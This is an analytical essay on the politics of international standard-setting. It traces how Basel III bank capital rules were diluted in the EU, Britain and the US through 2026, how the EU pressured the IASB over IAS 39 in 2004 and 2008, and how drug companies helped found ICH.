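According to press reports in 2017, the United States wanted a floor of 75% and France refused to go above 70%. The final figure was 72.5%, halfway between the two. European negotiators also won two concessions that the Bundesbank's Andreas Dombret had demanded after he turned against the floor. The committee cut the assumed loss on an ordinary unsecured company loan to 40% and abolished the 1.06 multiplier. It also gave banks until 2027 to meet the full floor, and extended that deadline to 2028 during the pandemic.

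### Europe and Britain

The European Union began to apply most of the package in January 2025, two years after the committee's revised starting date. The EU's floor started at 50% and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The bank in the example above needed no extra capital in 2025, because its models already gave a figure of 50.

European legislators also changed what goes into the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give a company without a rating a weight of 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation, provided that the bank itself puts the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. Suppose a bank has lent 100 million to such companies, all with an estimated probability of exactly 0.5%. With the new 40% loss assumption, the Basel formula gives risk-weighted assets of about 61.9 million:

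- Under the accord, the floor is 72.5% of 100 million, so the bank counts 72.5 million and needs 5.8 million of capital.
- Under the European relief, the floor is 72.5% of 65 million, or 47.1 million. The bank counts the modelled 61.9 million and needs just under 5 million.

The relief therefore depends on the bank's own estimate, although the committee created the floor to make such estimates matter less. Some safe home mortgages get a similar temporary discount. Not all regulators sided with the banks. In 2022, senior officials of the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority publicly urged legislators to keep to the accord.

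Britain treated companies without ratings more evenly. Its rules let a bank apply a 65% risk weight to those it judges to be of good quality only if it applies 135% to the others. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, expected the whole package to raise large banks' capital requirements by less than 1%.

The British changes have mostly been to the timetable. The authority first planned to introduce the rules in January 2025, then postponed them three times, finally to January 2027. It kept the 2030 date for the full floor, so banks will have less time to adjust once the rules begin. In July 2025 it also proposed delaying the new rules on trading models until 2028. By then, the European Commission had postponed its own trading rules twice, to January 2027.

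### The American proposal of 2023

American regulators' first plan was stricter than the accord in several places. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies proposed to abolish internal models for credit risk and to add 20 percentage points to the accord's risk weights for home mortgages. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work. The Fed's Board voted 4–2 to seek comments, with Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller against.

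Banks campaigned against the plan in an unusually public way. The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks, bought television advertisements during football games, and the heads of the eight largest banks criticised the plan before a Senate committee that December. Banking associations also argued that the agencies had relied on unpublished data, an argument they could use in a lawsuit. The agencies then collected more data from banks and extended the consultation.

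Civil-rights and housing groups also objected, because they feared that the higher mortgage weights would make it harder for people with small deposits to buy a home. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman, later told a hearing that the plan had critics on both sides of politics, as the ABA Banking Journal reported. The critics had a good case on mortgages, since the agencies had gone further than the Basel Committee thought necessary.

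In a September 2024 speech, Michael Barr described a softer version that would have raised core capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%, about half the original increase. The agencies never issued it. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Barr gave up the supervision post in early 2025 but stayed on the Board, and Bowman took over the post that June.

### The three proposals of March 2026

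Bowman told senators on 26 February 2026 that the three agencies had agreed on a new plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bowman Says US Regulators Reached Consensus on Basel Plan* (2026). They published it on 19 March as three proposals, which the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) summarises:

- **The Basel proposal** applies mainly to the largest international banks. They would calculate their requirement once instead of twice, without internal models for credit risk but with new charges for operational and trading risks.
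- **The standardised proposal** applies to most other banks and lowers many of their risk weights, especially for mortgages. Banks with at least 100 billion dollars of assets would also have to count unrealised losses on certain securities, a lesson from the bank failures of 2023.
- **The surcharge proposal** changes the extra requirement for the eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important, known as G-SIBs.

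The Fed's Board voted 6–1 to put each of them out for consultation, with Barr against, and comments closed on 18 June. On 30 September the Board also finished a separate reform of its stress tests, by another 6–1 vote (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the results determine part of its capital requirement.

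Bowman returned to Congress on 1 December 2026 to testify before the House Financial Services Committee (*Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation*, 2026). She expected the Fed to vote on the final capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). The Board has scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

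### Why the percentages differ

Published estimates of how the American plans would change capital requirements range from an increase of 19% to a cut of nearly 8%, largely because the estimates cover different rules and banks. Core capital, or common equity tier 1, is mainly shareholders' money. Tier 1 capital is core capital plus a few other instruments that absorb losses.

| Rules counted | Banks | Change in requirement |
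|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | All affected holding companies | +16%, core capital |
| 2023 proposal | Largest banks only | +19%, core capital |
| Barr's 2024 plan | G-SIBs | +9%, core capital |
| Basel proposal of March 2026 alone | Largest international banks | +1.6%, tier 1 |
| All the proposals of March 2026 | Largest international banks | −2.4%, core capital |
| The same, with the stress-test changes as proposed | Largest international banks | −4.8%, core capital |
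| The same, with the new leverage rule | G-SIBs | −6.0%, tier 1 |

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the agencies' 16% figure for the 2023 proposal and the 9% figure for Barr's 2024 plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives the 1.6% figure. It also gives 9% for the 2023 proposal, far below the agencies' 16%, so the service presumably measured something different. The match with the 9% for Barr's plan is a coincidence.

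Fed staff gave the 2.4% and 4.8% figures at the March meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). They put the fall for the whole banking system at 117 billion dollars of tier 1 capital, a little under 6% of what banks hold. The fall was 3% for other large banks, or 5.2% with the stress-test changes, and 7.8% for banks with less than 100 billion dollars of assets. Small banks gained more in percentage terms than the largest, which counts against the view that the package served only Wall Street.

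### Barr's dissent

Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, supported adopting Basel III but called cuts of this size unnecessary and unwise. He counted more than 20 material points on which the Basel proposal was weaker than the accord. He said each might be defensible by itself, but together they made the rules much weaker.

Barr's clearest example is trading. The accord lets banks use their own models for market risk, but its output floor limits how far a model can lower the result. The American proposal drops that floor and makes the result of the regulator's standardised method a cap, so a bank gains whether its model gives a low result or a high one. Suppose the standardised method gives 100 for a bank that only trades. If the bank's model gives 50, the bank counts 72.5 under the accord and 50 under the proposal. If the model gives 130, the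 bank counts 130 under the accord and 100 under the proposal.

The total effect is less clear. Barr said the market-risk and stress-test changes together would lower the largest banks' requirements by 5.8%. Staff agreed on a fall of about 6% for market risk defined narrowly, but found a moderate increase once they added the charges for derivatives and for operational risk from trading.

Barr also objected to the new surcharge, which would cut the largest banks' core requirements by 3.8%, or $33 billion. Part of the surcharge depends on short-term wholesale funding, money that banks borrow from other institutions for short periods and can lose quickly in a panic. The Fed originally intended this part to make up 20% of a bank's score, but it has made up about 30%, and the proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr replied that if banks rely on such funding more than the Fed expected, the danger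 is also greater.

Barr and the staff measured that reliance differently. Barr pointed out that short-term funding had grown from about 30% to 40% of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Staff said that it had stayed at around 20% of total assets, and that risk-weighted assets were a poor measure because banks had bought more low-risk assets since the pandemic. The staff's argument about growth is stronger, but it does not answer Barr's point about the level. When Vice Chair Philip Jefferson asked whether the funding had become more likely to be withdrawn in a crisis, staff said they had not studied it.

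The order of the reforms also troubled Barr. In late 2025 the agencies had relaxed the largest banks' leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights. Supporters said this would have little effect because the risk-based rules were so strong. A few months later the agencies proposed to weaken those rules too. According to Barr, the earlier change makes the fall in tier 1 requirements 0.6 percentage points larger for the biggest holding companies and 2.3 points larger for the biggest deposit-taking banks they own.

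### The case for lower requirements

Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, said that regulators should re-examine their rules from time to time and that some of those written after the 2008 crisis needed adjusting. He also said that the Basel proposal preserved the overall level of core requirements for the largest banks. This is compatible with Barr's figures, which cover all the recent changes and not just that proposal.

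Bowman argued that excessive requirements on safe activities had pushed mortgages and business loans to lenders outside the banking system. She also said that abolishing internal models for credit risk, the largest departure from the accord, would leave American banks with higher capital requirements than their foreign competitors. Fed staff said that the proposal was still stricter overall than the Basel standard. If that is right, Barr's 20 deviations are concessions in a rule that still exceeds the international minimum, and comparing the rule with the accord is not enough to show that it is too weak.

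Bowman's example about credit ratings is less persuasive. She noted that American law forbids regulators to use them, and said the proposal therefore had to treat good companies without publicly traded securities differently. But the accord already has a method for countries with such a ban, which allows a weight of 65% for financially sound companies if they have securities listed on an exchange. The American proposal drops the listing condition, though the ban did not require that change. Staff defended it on the ground that small businesses are almost never listed.

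Waller's main concern was double counting. The Basel rules and the Fed's stress tests both require capital for trading and operational losses, so adopting the Basel rules without changing the tests would make banks hold capital twice for some of the same risks. He also wanted the surcharge to keep pace with the economy. In 1930, he said, the largest bank in the world had assets of 6 billion dollars, which today would make it a community bank. Governor Lisa Cook agreed that the old formula was out of date, but preferred to measure each bank against the financial system. That would avoid any suspicion that the Fed had chosen its adjustment to reach a particular result.

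The staff denied having a target for total capital, but they compared the outcome with 2019 and found that the proposals mostly offset the increases since then. They expected more lending and only an immaterial rise in the chance of bank failures. Banks may instead pay some of the savings to shareholders. Gayed recommends shares in JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, because it could use the lower requirements to increase payouts. One investor's recommendation is weak evidence of what banks will do, but lower requirements leave them to choose between lending more and paying out more.

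Banks and other businesses wanted much of what the agencies proposed. The American Bankers Association, the Financial Services Forum and 14 other business groups had jointly asked for changes to the Basel plan, the surcharge, the stress tests and the leverage rules, according to the ABA Banking Journal. By March 2026 the agencies had proposed or finished changes to all four.

### Competition to loosen

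Barr feared that a weak American version would start a "race to the bottom" among countries. If New York requires less capital for a trade than London does, a bank can save money by booking the trade in New York. British regulators then face pressure to lower their requirement, even if they think it is right. Each country may want all of them to keep the strict rule but not want to be the only one that does.

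The delays in Europe fit this account. When the British authority postponed its rules in January 2025, it said it was waiting for more clarity about American plans. The European Commission gave similar reasons for postponing its trading rules. American politicians make the same argument about foreign rules. Andy Barr, for example, complained that regulators had made American banks hold more capital than other countries require.

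So far the evidence shows countries waiting for one another more than undercutting one another's rules. Britain and the European Union are still committed to the full 72.5% floor by 2030. But delay is worth money to a bank that would need more capital under the new rules, and each country's delay makes the next one easier to justify.

The Basel Committee can do little about this. In 2014 it judged the European Union's version of the earlier Basel III rules "materially non-compliant", and the Union kept the main exceptions. The WTO gives exporters a way to challenge food rules stricter than Codex, but nobody can bring a similar case against a bank rule weaker than the Basel standard. The committee also has reason to tolerate American exceptions because it depends on American participation. Bowman said in March that she would question whether the United States should take part if the committee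 demanded blind adherence.

### Capture, a change of government or a correction

Part of the American retreat was a reasonable correction that did not weaken the international standard. It lowered the 2023 mortgage weights, which were higher than the accord's, to the accord's level. Waller's complaint about double counting was also reasonable. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the new plan for similar reasons in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

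A good-faith correction should raise some requirements and lower others. The Basel proposal does this to some extent, although the stress-test changes offset most of the increase. The standardised proposal looks more one-sided because, according to Barr, it includes the lower risk weights from the Basel proposal but omits most of the higher ones. Selective corrections like this can leave banks with too little capital.

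The change of government explains the timing of the 2026 plan better than any new evidence about risk. Bowman had voted against the 2023 proposal long before she took charge of supervision. In December 2025 nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged the agencies not to restrict credit unnecessarily, according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025). But Barr had already halved the proposed capital increase for the largest banks before the election, so the new government cannot explain that first weakening. The Board's votes to seek comments are also weak evidence of what its members supported. Powell, Jefferson and Cook voted to seek comments on both the 2023 and the 2026 plans, and Jefferson and Cook said in March that they had not decided how to vote on final rules.

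Critics who suspect capture point to the people who worked on the plan. In May 2025 the Reuters journalist Christy relayed a report that Bowman had chosen three new staff members: Randall Guynn, a lawyer from Davis Polk; Aleksandra Wells, from the government affairs unit of Goldman Sachs; and Francisco Covas, head of research at the Bank Policy Institute. Guynn had represented the largest American lenders, according to *US Fed to tap former Wall Street lawyer Guynn* (Schroeder and Prentice, 2026). By March 2026 he was the Fed's director of supervision and regulation. Covas answered Cook's questions about the combined effect of the proposals.

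Dennis Kelleher of the campaign group Better Markets compared Guynn's appointment to making an arsonist the fire chief, according to Common Dreams' *‘Arsonist as Fire Chief’*. Kelleher assumes what he needs to prove. Covas and Wells had worked at the Fed before they worked for the industry, and Bowman opposed the stricter plan before she hired any of them. Still, their careers make it more likely that the banks' view of each technical choice got a sympathetic hearing. According to Covas's biography on the website of SIFMA, a securities industry association, his earlier research at another bank association supported that association's advocacy for the banks that owned it.

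Lobbying probably caused much of the 2024 retreat, since the same officials who wrote the strict plan softened it within fourteen months, amid an intense campaign. Some of their changes were improvements, so the retreat does not clearly count as capture. In 2026 the change of government seems to have mattered most, and capture more plausibly explains particular provisions than the whole package. The most likely example is the cap on market risk. A regulator could argue that a bank should not have to hold more capital because its own model is stricter than the standard method, but neither American law nor the overlap with the stress tests obviously requires a cap instead of a floor.

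To separate these explanations, researchers could find where each of Barr's 20-odd deviations first appeared. If most first appeared in letters from large banks, and no official had raised them independently, lobbying would be a more likely cause than the politics of the new appointees. Researchers could also compare the March proposals with the final text. If the agencies remove the increases that banks disliked and keep the cuts that outside experts disliked, it will be harder to call the result a correction.

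The Fed's internal drafts and meeting records would be even more useful, because they could show who proposed the cap and whether staff advised against it. They could also show whether Guynn or Covas worked on provisions that their former clients or employer had requested. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Guynn about the ethics requirements that apply to him, but complying with them would show only that he was allowed to work on the plan.

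## Political threats against a standard setter: banks and accounting rules

Countries that disliked parts of Basel III weakened them at home and left the international text alone. The European Union went further in accounting. In 2004 it adopted an international standard but left parts of it out. When it threatened to do so again in 2008, the IASB rewrote the standard within a week.

Both disputes were about IAS 39, the IASB's standard for financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. Banks cared about it because supervisors usually start from a bank's published accounts when they work out its capital.

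### One bond in three sets of accounts

Suppose a bank buys a bond for 100, which the borrower will repay in five years. The bank has assets of 1,000, all with a risk weight of 100%, and capital of 80, exactly the 8% it needs. Then a crisis begins and the bond's market price drops to 70, although the borrower is still paying interest on time.

Fair value is the price at which the bank could sell the bond today. Amortised cost is the price the bank paid, adjusted gradually towards the amount it will get back. IAS 39 used both. As Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2017), in *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis*, explain, the treatment depended on the category in which the bank had put the bond. Leaving out tax, the fall in price has these effects:

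| Category | Value in the accounts | Effect on profit | Effect on shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| Available for sale | 70 | 0 | −30 |
| Loans, or bonds held to maturity | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the bond is in the trading category, the bank's capital falls from 80 to 50 and the bank breaches its requirement. If the bond is in the held-to-maturity category, the bank still reports capital of 80. If it is in the available-for-sale category, the result depends on the country, because only some supervisors counted such losses when they calculated capital.

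Under amortised cost, a bank had to write the bond down only after a specific event, such as a default, and not just because its market price had fallen. This gives a fair picture if the borrower eventually repays everything and the bank can hold the bond until then. But if the price fell because the borrower will probably default, amortised cost hides a loss, and the bank may go on paying dividends it cannot afford.

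### The carve-out of 2004

More than 7,000 listed European companies had to switch to the IASB's standards in January 2005. A few months before that deadline, the EU had adopted most of the standards but still not IAS 39. French banks were especially hostile to IAS 39, and in 2003 President Jacques Chirac had complained to the head of the European Commission about the IASB's plans.

The banks objected most to the rules on hedging. Customers can empty a current account at any time, but most leave money there for years, so banks treat the total as long-term borrowing at a fixed rate. They often offset the interest-rate risk with swaps, contracts that exchange fixed payments for variable ones. If interest rates rise, a swap might lose 10 while the cheap deposits become worth 10 more to the bank. IAS 39 required the bank to show the loss on the swap but not the gain on the deposits, so it would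 report a loss of 10 when it had lost nothing. Hedge accounting lets a company show both changes together, but IAS 39's conditions ruled it out for these deposits.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum of the Commission Services on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2004) lists three options for the EU: leaving out parts of the standard, exempting banks from it altogether, or postponing it. Only a few member states wanted to exempt banks, and a delay would have rewarded companies that had not prepared. On 1 October 2004 a qualified majority of member states supported leaving parts out, and on 19 November the Commission adopted the standard without those parts, which people called "carve-outs".

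One carve-out loosened the hedging rules. The other removed part of the fair value option, which let companies choose to measure any financial asset or debt at fair value. Accountancy Age's *IAS39 carve out removed after EC endorsement* attributes both to opposition from financial institutions. But the Commission's answers to common questions, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *European Union* (2005), attribute the second to the European Central Bank and bank supervisors. They had good reason to worry, since under the full option a company in trouble could have reported a profit because its own debt had fallen in price.

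The Commission said that the hedging carve-out reflected criticism by many European banks. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but weaker evidence of capture, because the banks had a reasonable case. Thousands of deposits are more predictable as a group than individually, and supervisors already accepted how banks hedged them.

The Commission also denied that it was setting a precedent for other lobbying groups and expected the IASB to solve the hedging problem by autumn 2005. The IASB did narrow the fair value option, and the Commission ended its carve-out from that option in November 2005. The hedging carve-out is still in force. Once European banks had it, they had little reason to help end it. In October 2008 the IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, told the trustees that the board had asked European bankers what they would need to give it up and that they had not replied, according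 to an observer's account in IAS Plus' *Meeting of the IASC Foundation Trustees* (2008).

### Eight days in October 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, trading in many mortgage securities almost stopped and their prices collapsed. Many European banks held such securities in their trading portfolios, and IAS 39 did not let the banks move these to a category measured at amortised cost. American rules allowed this in rare circumstances, so European politicians could present a change to IAS 39 as a matter of fair competition.

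On 7 October the EU's finance ministers urged the IASB to resolve the matter with its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The ministers wanted a solution by the end of the month that banks could use in their third-quarter accounts, according to Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008), a copy of a Commission press release. They also welcomed the Commission's readiness to act itself.

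The IASB had already said on 3 October that it would try to remove the differences from American rules. Its trustees unanimously supported this plan on 9 October (IASC Foundation, *Trustees support IASB's accelerated steps on the credit crisis*, 2008). That day, Tweedie was still talking about a consultation of perhaps one week. On Monday 13 October, the board changed IAS 39 without consultation. EFRAG, the EU's advisory group on accounting, approved the new text the next day, and the Commission adopted it on 15 October. By contrast, the technical discussions before the 2004 carve-outs had lasted almost three years.

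In its press release, the IASB (2008) said the change met European leaders' request and brought its rules closer to American rules. Tweedie was franker a month later, telling the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that the board had faced "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner in charge, had said in a speech that he had legislation ready for another carve-out.

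The details of that legislation explain why the IASB gave in. The Commission could delete words from a standard but not add any, so it would have removed the restrictions on moving assets without replacing them. Tweedie feared banks would then move assets at the price they had originally paid, without telling anyone. The IASB's own version made banks use the fair value on the date of the transfer and disclose later changes in fair value in the notes to their accounts. Tweedie also thought a second carve-out would end American plans to adopt international standards. *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (Accountancy Age, 2008) reported that he considered resigning.

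In a large concession, the new rule let a bank that moved an asset before 1 November backdate the transfer to any day from 1 July. In late October, the bank in the example could see that its bond had been worth 100 on 1 July and 70 on 30 September. By backdating the transfer to 1 July, the bank could record the bond at 100 and remove the loss of 30 from its third-quarter results. Without backdating, it would have had to move the bond at the lower price and keep the loss.

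The original text was unclear about when backdating had to stop, and the IASB issued a corrected version in November, according to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008). Tweedie blamed a mistake in the transition rules on the lack of consultation. But consultation might not have prevented all backdating, because the finance ministers had asked for a rule that covered the third quarter.

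In late October the Commission sent the IASB three further requests, described in IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). One was to let banks reclassify assets they had chosen to measure at fair value. American rules prohibited this, as a table in the IASB's press release showed, so European banks would have gained an advantage over American ones. This makes it less likely that equal treatment was the Commission's only aim. The IASB held public meetings in London, the United States and Tokyo. It did not add this option to IAS 39, and the EU did not carry out its threat.

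### Which banks reclassified

Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023), in *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, studied 302 listed banks in 39 countries that used the IASB's standards in 2008. They found that 124 banks reclassified assets and that 82 of these had more regulatory capital as a result, by about 19.1 billion euros in total. This was about 9% of the capital that the banks gained or preserved that year through the measures in the study:

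| Measure in 2008 | Banks | Capital gained or preserved (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Government support | 53 | 107.8 |
| Smaller provisions for bad loans | 148 | 35.8 |
| Share issues and similar transactions | 92 | 29.7 |
| Deferred tax assets | 102 | 23.7 |
| Reclassification | 82 | 19.1 |
| Asset sales | 62 | 3.6 |

The gain was small for most of the 82 banks, with a median of 0.09% of risk-weighted assets. But a few gained more than 1%, a large amount when the international minimum for tier 1 capital was 4%.

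Banks with little capital to spare used the option most. Banks whose capital exceeded the minimum by more than the median amount were about 19 percentage points less likely to reclassify than other banks. Weak banks may also have wanted to report higher profits, but a comparison between countries suggests that capital mattered too. Where supervisors already ignored some or all price changes on assets available for sale, moving these assets did less for a bank's capital, and reclassifying banks were about 17 percentage points less likely to move them. A bank that cared only about its profits would have had no reason to behave differently in those countries.

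According to the study, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), the bank association that had promoted internal models for Basel II, also led the lobbying for the option. Its members were about 16 percentage points more likely to reclassify than other banks with similar capital, profits and holdings. This suggests that the IIF asked for something its members needed, but it doesn't show that its lobbying produced the rule. British witnesses blamed French banks for the EU's threat, but only five of the 19 French banks in the sample reclassified, compared with 13 of the 21 Italian banks.

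In 2009 only eight banks gained capital from reclassifying, and the total fell to about 0.5 billion euros. Bischof and colleagues think the option was popular in 2008 because backdating let banks know in advance which losses they would avoid. Asset prices also recovered during 2009, which may have contributed to the decline by leaving banks with fewer losses to hide.

The accounting change did not reassure investors. Shares in the banks that later gained capital from it did about 0.9% worse than the market in the two days around the IASB's announcement, although this figure is uncertain because so much else happened in those days. In the following years, these banks had lower credit ratings than others and their share prices recovered more slowly. They were weaker to begin with, so the change may not have caused their later problems.

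### The case for relief in a frozen market

Supporters of the change argued that market prices had become a poor guide to what assets were worth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, complained in its *Statement on the Expected Vote to Relax Mark-to-Market, or "Fair Value," Accounting* that banks had to report losses on mortgage assets because someone else had sold similar ones in a panic, even if the borrowers were still paying.

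Such losses can also spread. After writing its bond down to 70, the bank has 50 of capital left. Under the 8% capital requirement, this supports only 625 of assets, so if the bank cannot raise new capital, it has to sell about 345 of its remaining 970. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and cause new losses at banks that have sold nothing. Tweedie himself accepted that accounting and capital rules together could have this effect.

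But he and Paul Boyle, the head of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, pointed out that supervisors could break the link without changing the accounts, by letting a bank leave out some market losses when it calculated its capital. Several countries already did this for assets available for sale. The bank would then have no need to sell, and investors would still see the lower price. This is a strong objection to the way the IASB gave relief, though not to relief itself. It is weaker for banks that depended on nervous lenders, because lenders may withdraw their money when they see low equity in the accounts, whatever the supervisor allows.

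Nobody has shown that reclassification prevented many forced sales. It preserved less than a fifth as much capital as governments provided. Bischof and colleagues (2017) interpret this modest effect as a sign that fair value accounting had done little to accelerate the crisis. If so, the EU forced the change to solve a problem that was smaller than banks claimed. The notes to the accounts limited the damage to investors, but some banks did not disclose everything they should have. Those banks account for most of the rise in the cost of trading reclassifying banks' shares, which suggests that investors were less sure what the banks were worth.

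### Congress and the FASB

American banks used similar arguments against the FASB. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, Paul Kanjorski, who chaired a House subcommittee on capital markets, warned that if standard setters did not act, "Congress will have no other option than to act itself". The FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, testified that softening economic effects was not the purpose of accounting standards, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009).

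Four days later the FASB proposed changes, and it adopted them on 2 April after little more than two weeks of consultation (*Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*). Banks gained more freedom to decide that a market price was wrong and to use a higher value. They also had to deduct less from their earnings when an asset got into trouble. *FASB Eases Mark-to-Market Rules* (Scannell, 2009) reports that the board dropped one proposal, which would have let companies ignore market prices in some cases, after critics objected. Even a very short consultation therefore allowed critics to change the rule, an opportunity that the IASB's procedure in October had not given them.

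Kanjorski's threat probably affected the timing of the FASB's changes more than their subject. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the FASB, had already recommended changes to fair value accounting in December 2008, and the FASB had started work on them on 18 February 2009. But members of Congress had been pressing both bodies since autumn 2008, so the FASB's earlier work was also done under political pressure. House Republicans listed their own letters and requests in *Mark to market timeline of events*.

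### Why the EU's threat worked

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that write global rules, including the IASB. They argue that when one such body has no serious rival, companies compete for influence inside it. Companies do best when their national organisations hear of proposals early and present a single position. In accounting this favoured American and British companies over those in continental Europe, so French and German banks had good reason to go through their governments.

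The IASB depends on countries to adopt its standards, which are more useful to each country when others use them too. According to Tweedie, 113 countries used or allowed the standards by late 2008, but the EU was by far the most important, and the United States was watching it. If the EU had left, others might have followed. The board had to take the threat seriously, because the Commission also had a text ready and could adopt it in days.

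Leaving would have hurt the EU too, because in 2007 the SEC had agreed to accept foreign companies' accounts without conversion to American rules only if they followed the IASB's standards in full. But ministers who feared that their banks would collapse within weeks were unlikely to care much about that, so the crisis made the EU less afraid of a split while the IASB still had as much to lose.

Tweedie said the threat changed the standard, so there is little doubt that it did. It is less certain that banks caused the threat. Stephen Haddrill, a former civil servant who represented British insurers, told the Treasury Committee that the Commission was under pressure from the French government, and that earlier objections had come from French finance. But he was not an insider, and governments had their own reason to act, since higher reported capital could reduce the cost of bailouts. Russell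 Picot, a banker at the same hearing, welcomed the October change but said most of those the Commission had consulted did not want a separate European solution. Banks lobbied for the change, and governments that feared bailouts had reason to want it too, so it is hard to say whether it would have happened without the lobbying.

### Oversight, a new standard and the surviving carve-out

Since 2009, a monitoring board has overseen the IASB's trustees and approved their appointment. The trustees had started work on this reform about a year before the October crisis, so the EU's threat did not cause it. They hoped official oversight would make the IASB harder to bully, but the reform also gave the Commission a seat on the board. Tweedie told MPs he had no assurance that the EU would not repeat its threat.

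The IASB was also changing how it raised money. The chairman of the trustees used to ask large companies for donations, which led to accusations that the companies were buying influence. Under the new system, countries paid roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. Britain's share was about £700,000, and no British company paid more than about £2,000 of it. This made it harder for a company to gain influence through donations, but it didn't protect the IASB from threats by governments.

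In 2014 the IASB completed IFRS 9, which replaced most of IAS 39 when it took effect in 2018. Banks now have to recognise losses on loans when they expect them, without waiting for a default, and can move an asset between categories only if they change how they manage it. Governments still seek relief for banks in a crisis. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress let American banks postpone a similar FASB standard on expected losses, and the European Central Bank recommended that banks use optimistic estimates.

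IFRS 9 left the old dispute about deposits unresolved. The IASB's *Risk Mitigation Accounting* (2025) explains that companies may keep using the hedging rules of IAS 39 until the board finishes a better method for risks that change constantly. European banks can therefore keep the carve-out. *Draft Comment Letter*, an EFRAG staff paper (Vinogradov, Bignozzi and colleagues, 2026), calls the carve-out widely used and the practical benchmark for many companies.

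The IASB proposed its new method in December 2025 and asked whether it should withdraw the rest of IAS 39. The published version of EFRAG's *Draft Comment Letter* (2026) says that the carve-out "significantly influenced" its views. EFRAG worries, for example, that the method may not suit banks that hedge their assets and their debts separately. In April, EFRAG decided to set up a working group on a modified version of the method. *Risk Mitigation Accounting* (Bignozzi, Heeralall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the IASB extended its consultation by four months, to 30 November 2026, to match the deadline for companies' test results.

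This has been an ordinary consultation so far, with no public threat like McCreevy's. But European banks have had an exemption for more than twenty years, and if they dislike the IASB's new method, they can ask the EU to keep the old rules. The IASB has to write its final text with that in mind.

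## Companies as founding members: the drug industry and ICH

Drug companies' associations helped to found ICH, the body that writes common guidelines for testing medicines, and company scientists drafted its guidelines with scientists from the regulators. No bank has ever had such a position in the Basel Committee. Because drug companies had this role, they did not need to work from outside, through politicians, as European banks did when they changed the IASB's rules.

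### How the companies got their seats

Six bodies founded ICH in 1990. The European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry each joined alongside the association of drug companies from its region: EFPIA in Europe, PhRMA (then called the PMA) in the United States and JPMA in Japan. All three associations represented companies that develop new drugs. Makers of generics, the cheaper copies sold after a patent expires, had no seat.

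The European Commission, not the companies, started the project, according to *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (Berman, 2011). The Commission had almost finished harmonising the drug rules of its twelve member states and wanted to extend the work to the United States and Japan. Because it had worked closely with EFPIA in Europe, it proposed working with industry in the same way. Some companies were lukewarm. For example, European firms that had learned to deal with Japanese rules feared losing their advantage over other foreign firms.

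The FDA was reluctant to negotiate with industry. But it was short of money, and during the AIDS epidemic patients and politicians attacked it for approving drugs more slowly than Europe. Common rules seemed likely to bring faster approvals and free expert help. ICH's founders could have worked through the World Health Organization (WHO), but they considered it slow, and it could not have accepted companies as co-sponsors. They expected to finish in three or four years.

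Regulators mainly wanted the companies' knowledge. About 95% of drug development took place inside companies, which also knew best how the three regions' rules differed. Relying on companies for knowledge in this way leads to information capture, though here the regulators chose to do so openly.

The three industry founders also paid for ICH's secretariat in Geneva, which was run by IFPMA, the international federation of the same research-based industry. A secretariat does not decide the content of guidelines, but regulators who were always short of staff came to rely on one financed by the industry they regulated.

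### From concept paper to guideline

A guideline starts as a concept paper, which explains the problem and why a common rule would help. Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug agency outlined the process in *Regulatory science*, a report on a 2014 symposium. The paper went to a Steering Committee, and an expert working group then developed the guideline. Companies and regulators had equal numbers of seats in both bodies, and both decided by consensus. Since 2015 an Assembly of all members and a smaller Management Committee have replaced the Steering Committee. The process now works like this:

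| Stage | What happens | The companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | The Management Committee recommends topics and the Assembly decides | Propose topics and help to reach consensus |
| Step 1 | An expert working group writes a technical document | Draft, and sometimes lead the group |
| Step 2a | The Assembly confirms that there is agreement on the document | Help to reach consensus |
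| Step 2b | Regulators endorse it as a draft guideline | Shut out |
| Step 3 | Regulators consult the public, and the experts revise the draft | Comment and help to revise, but cannot sign |
| Step 4 | Regulators adopt the guideline | Shut out |
| Step 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect | Comply |

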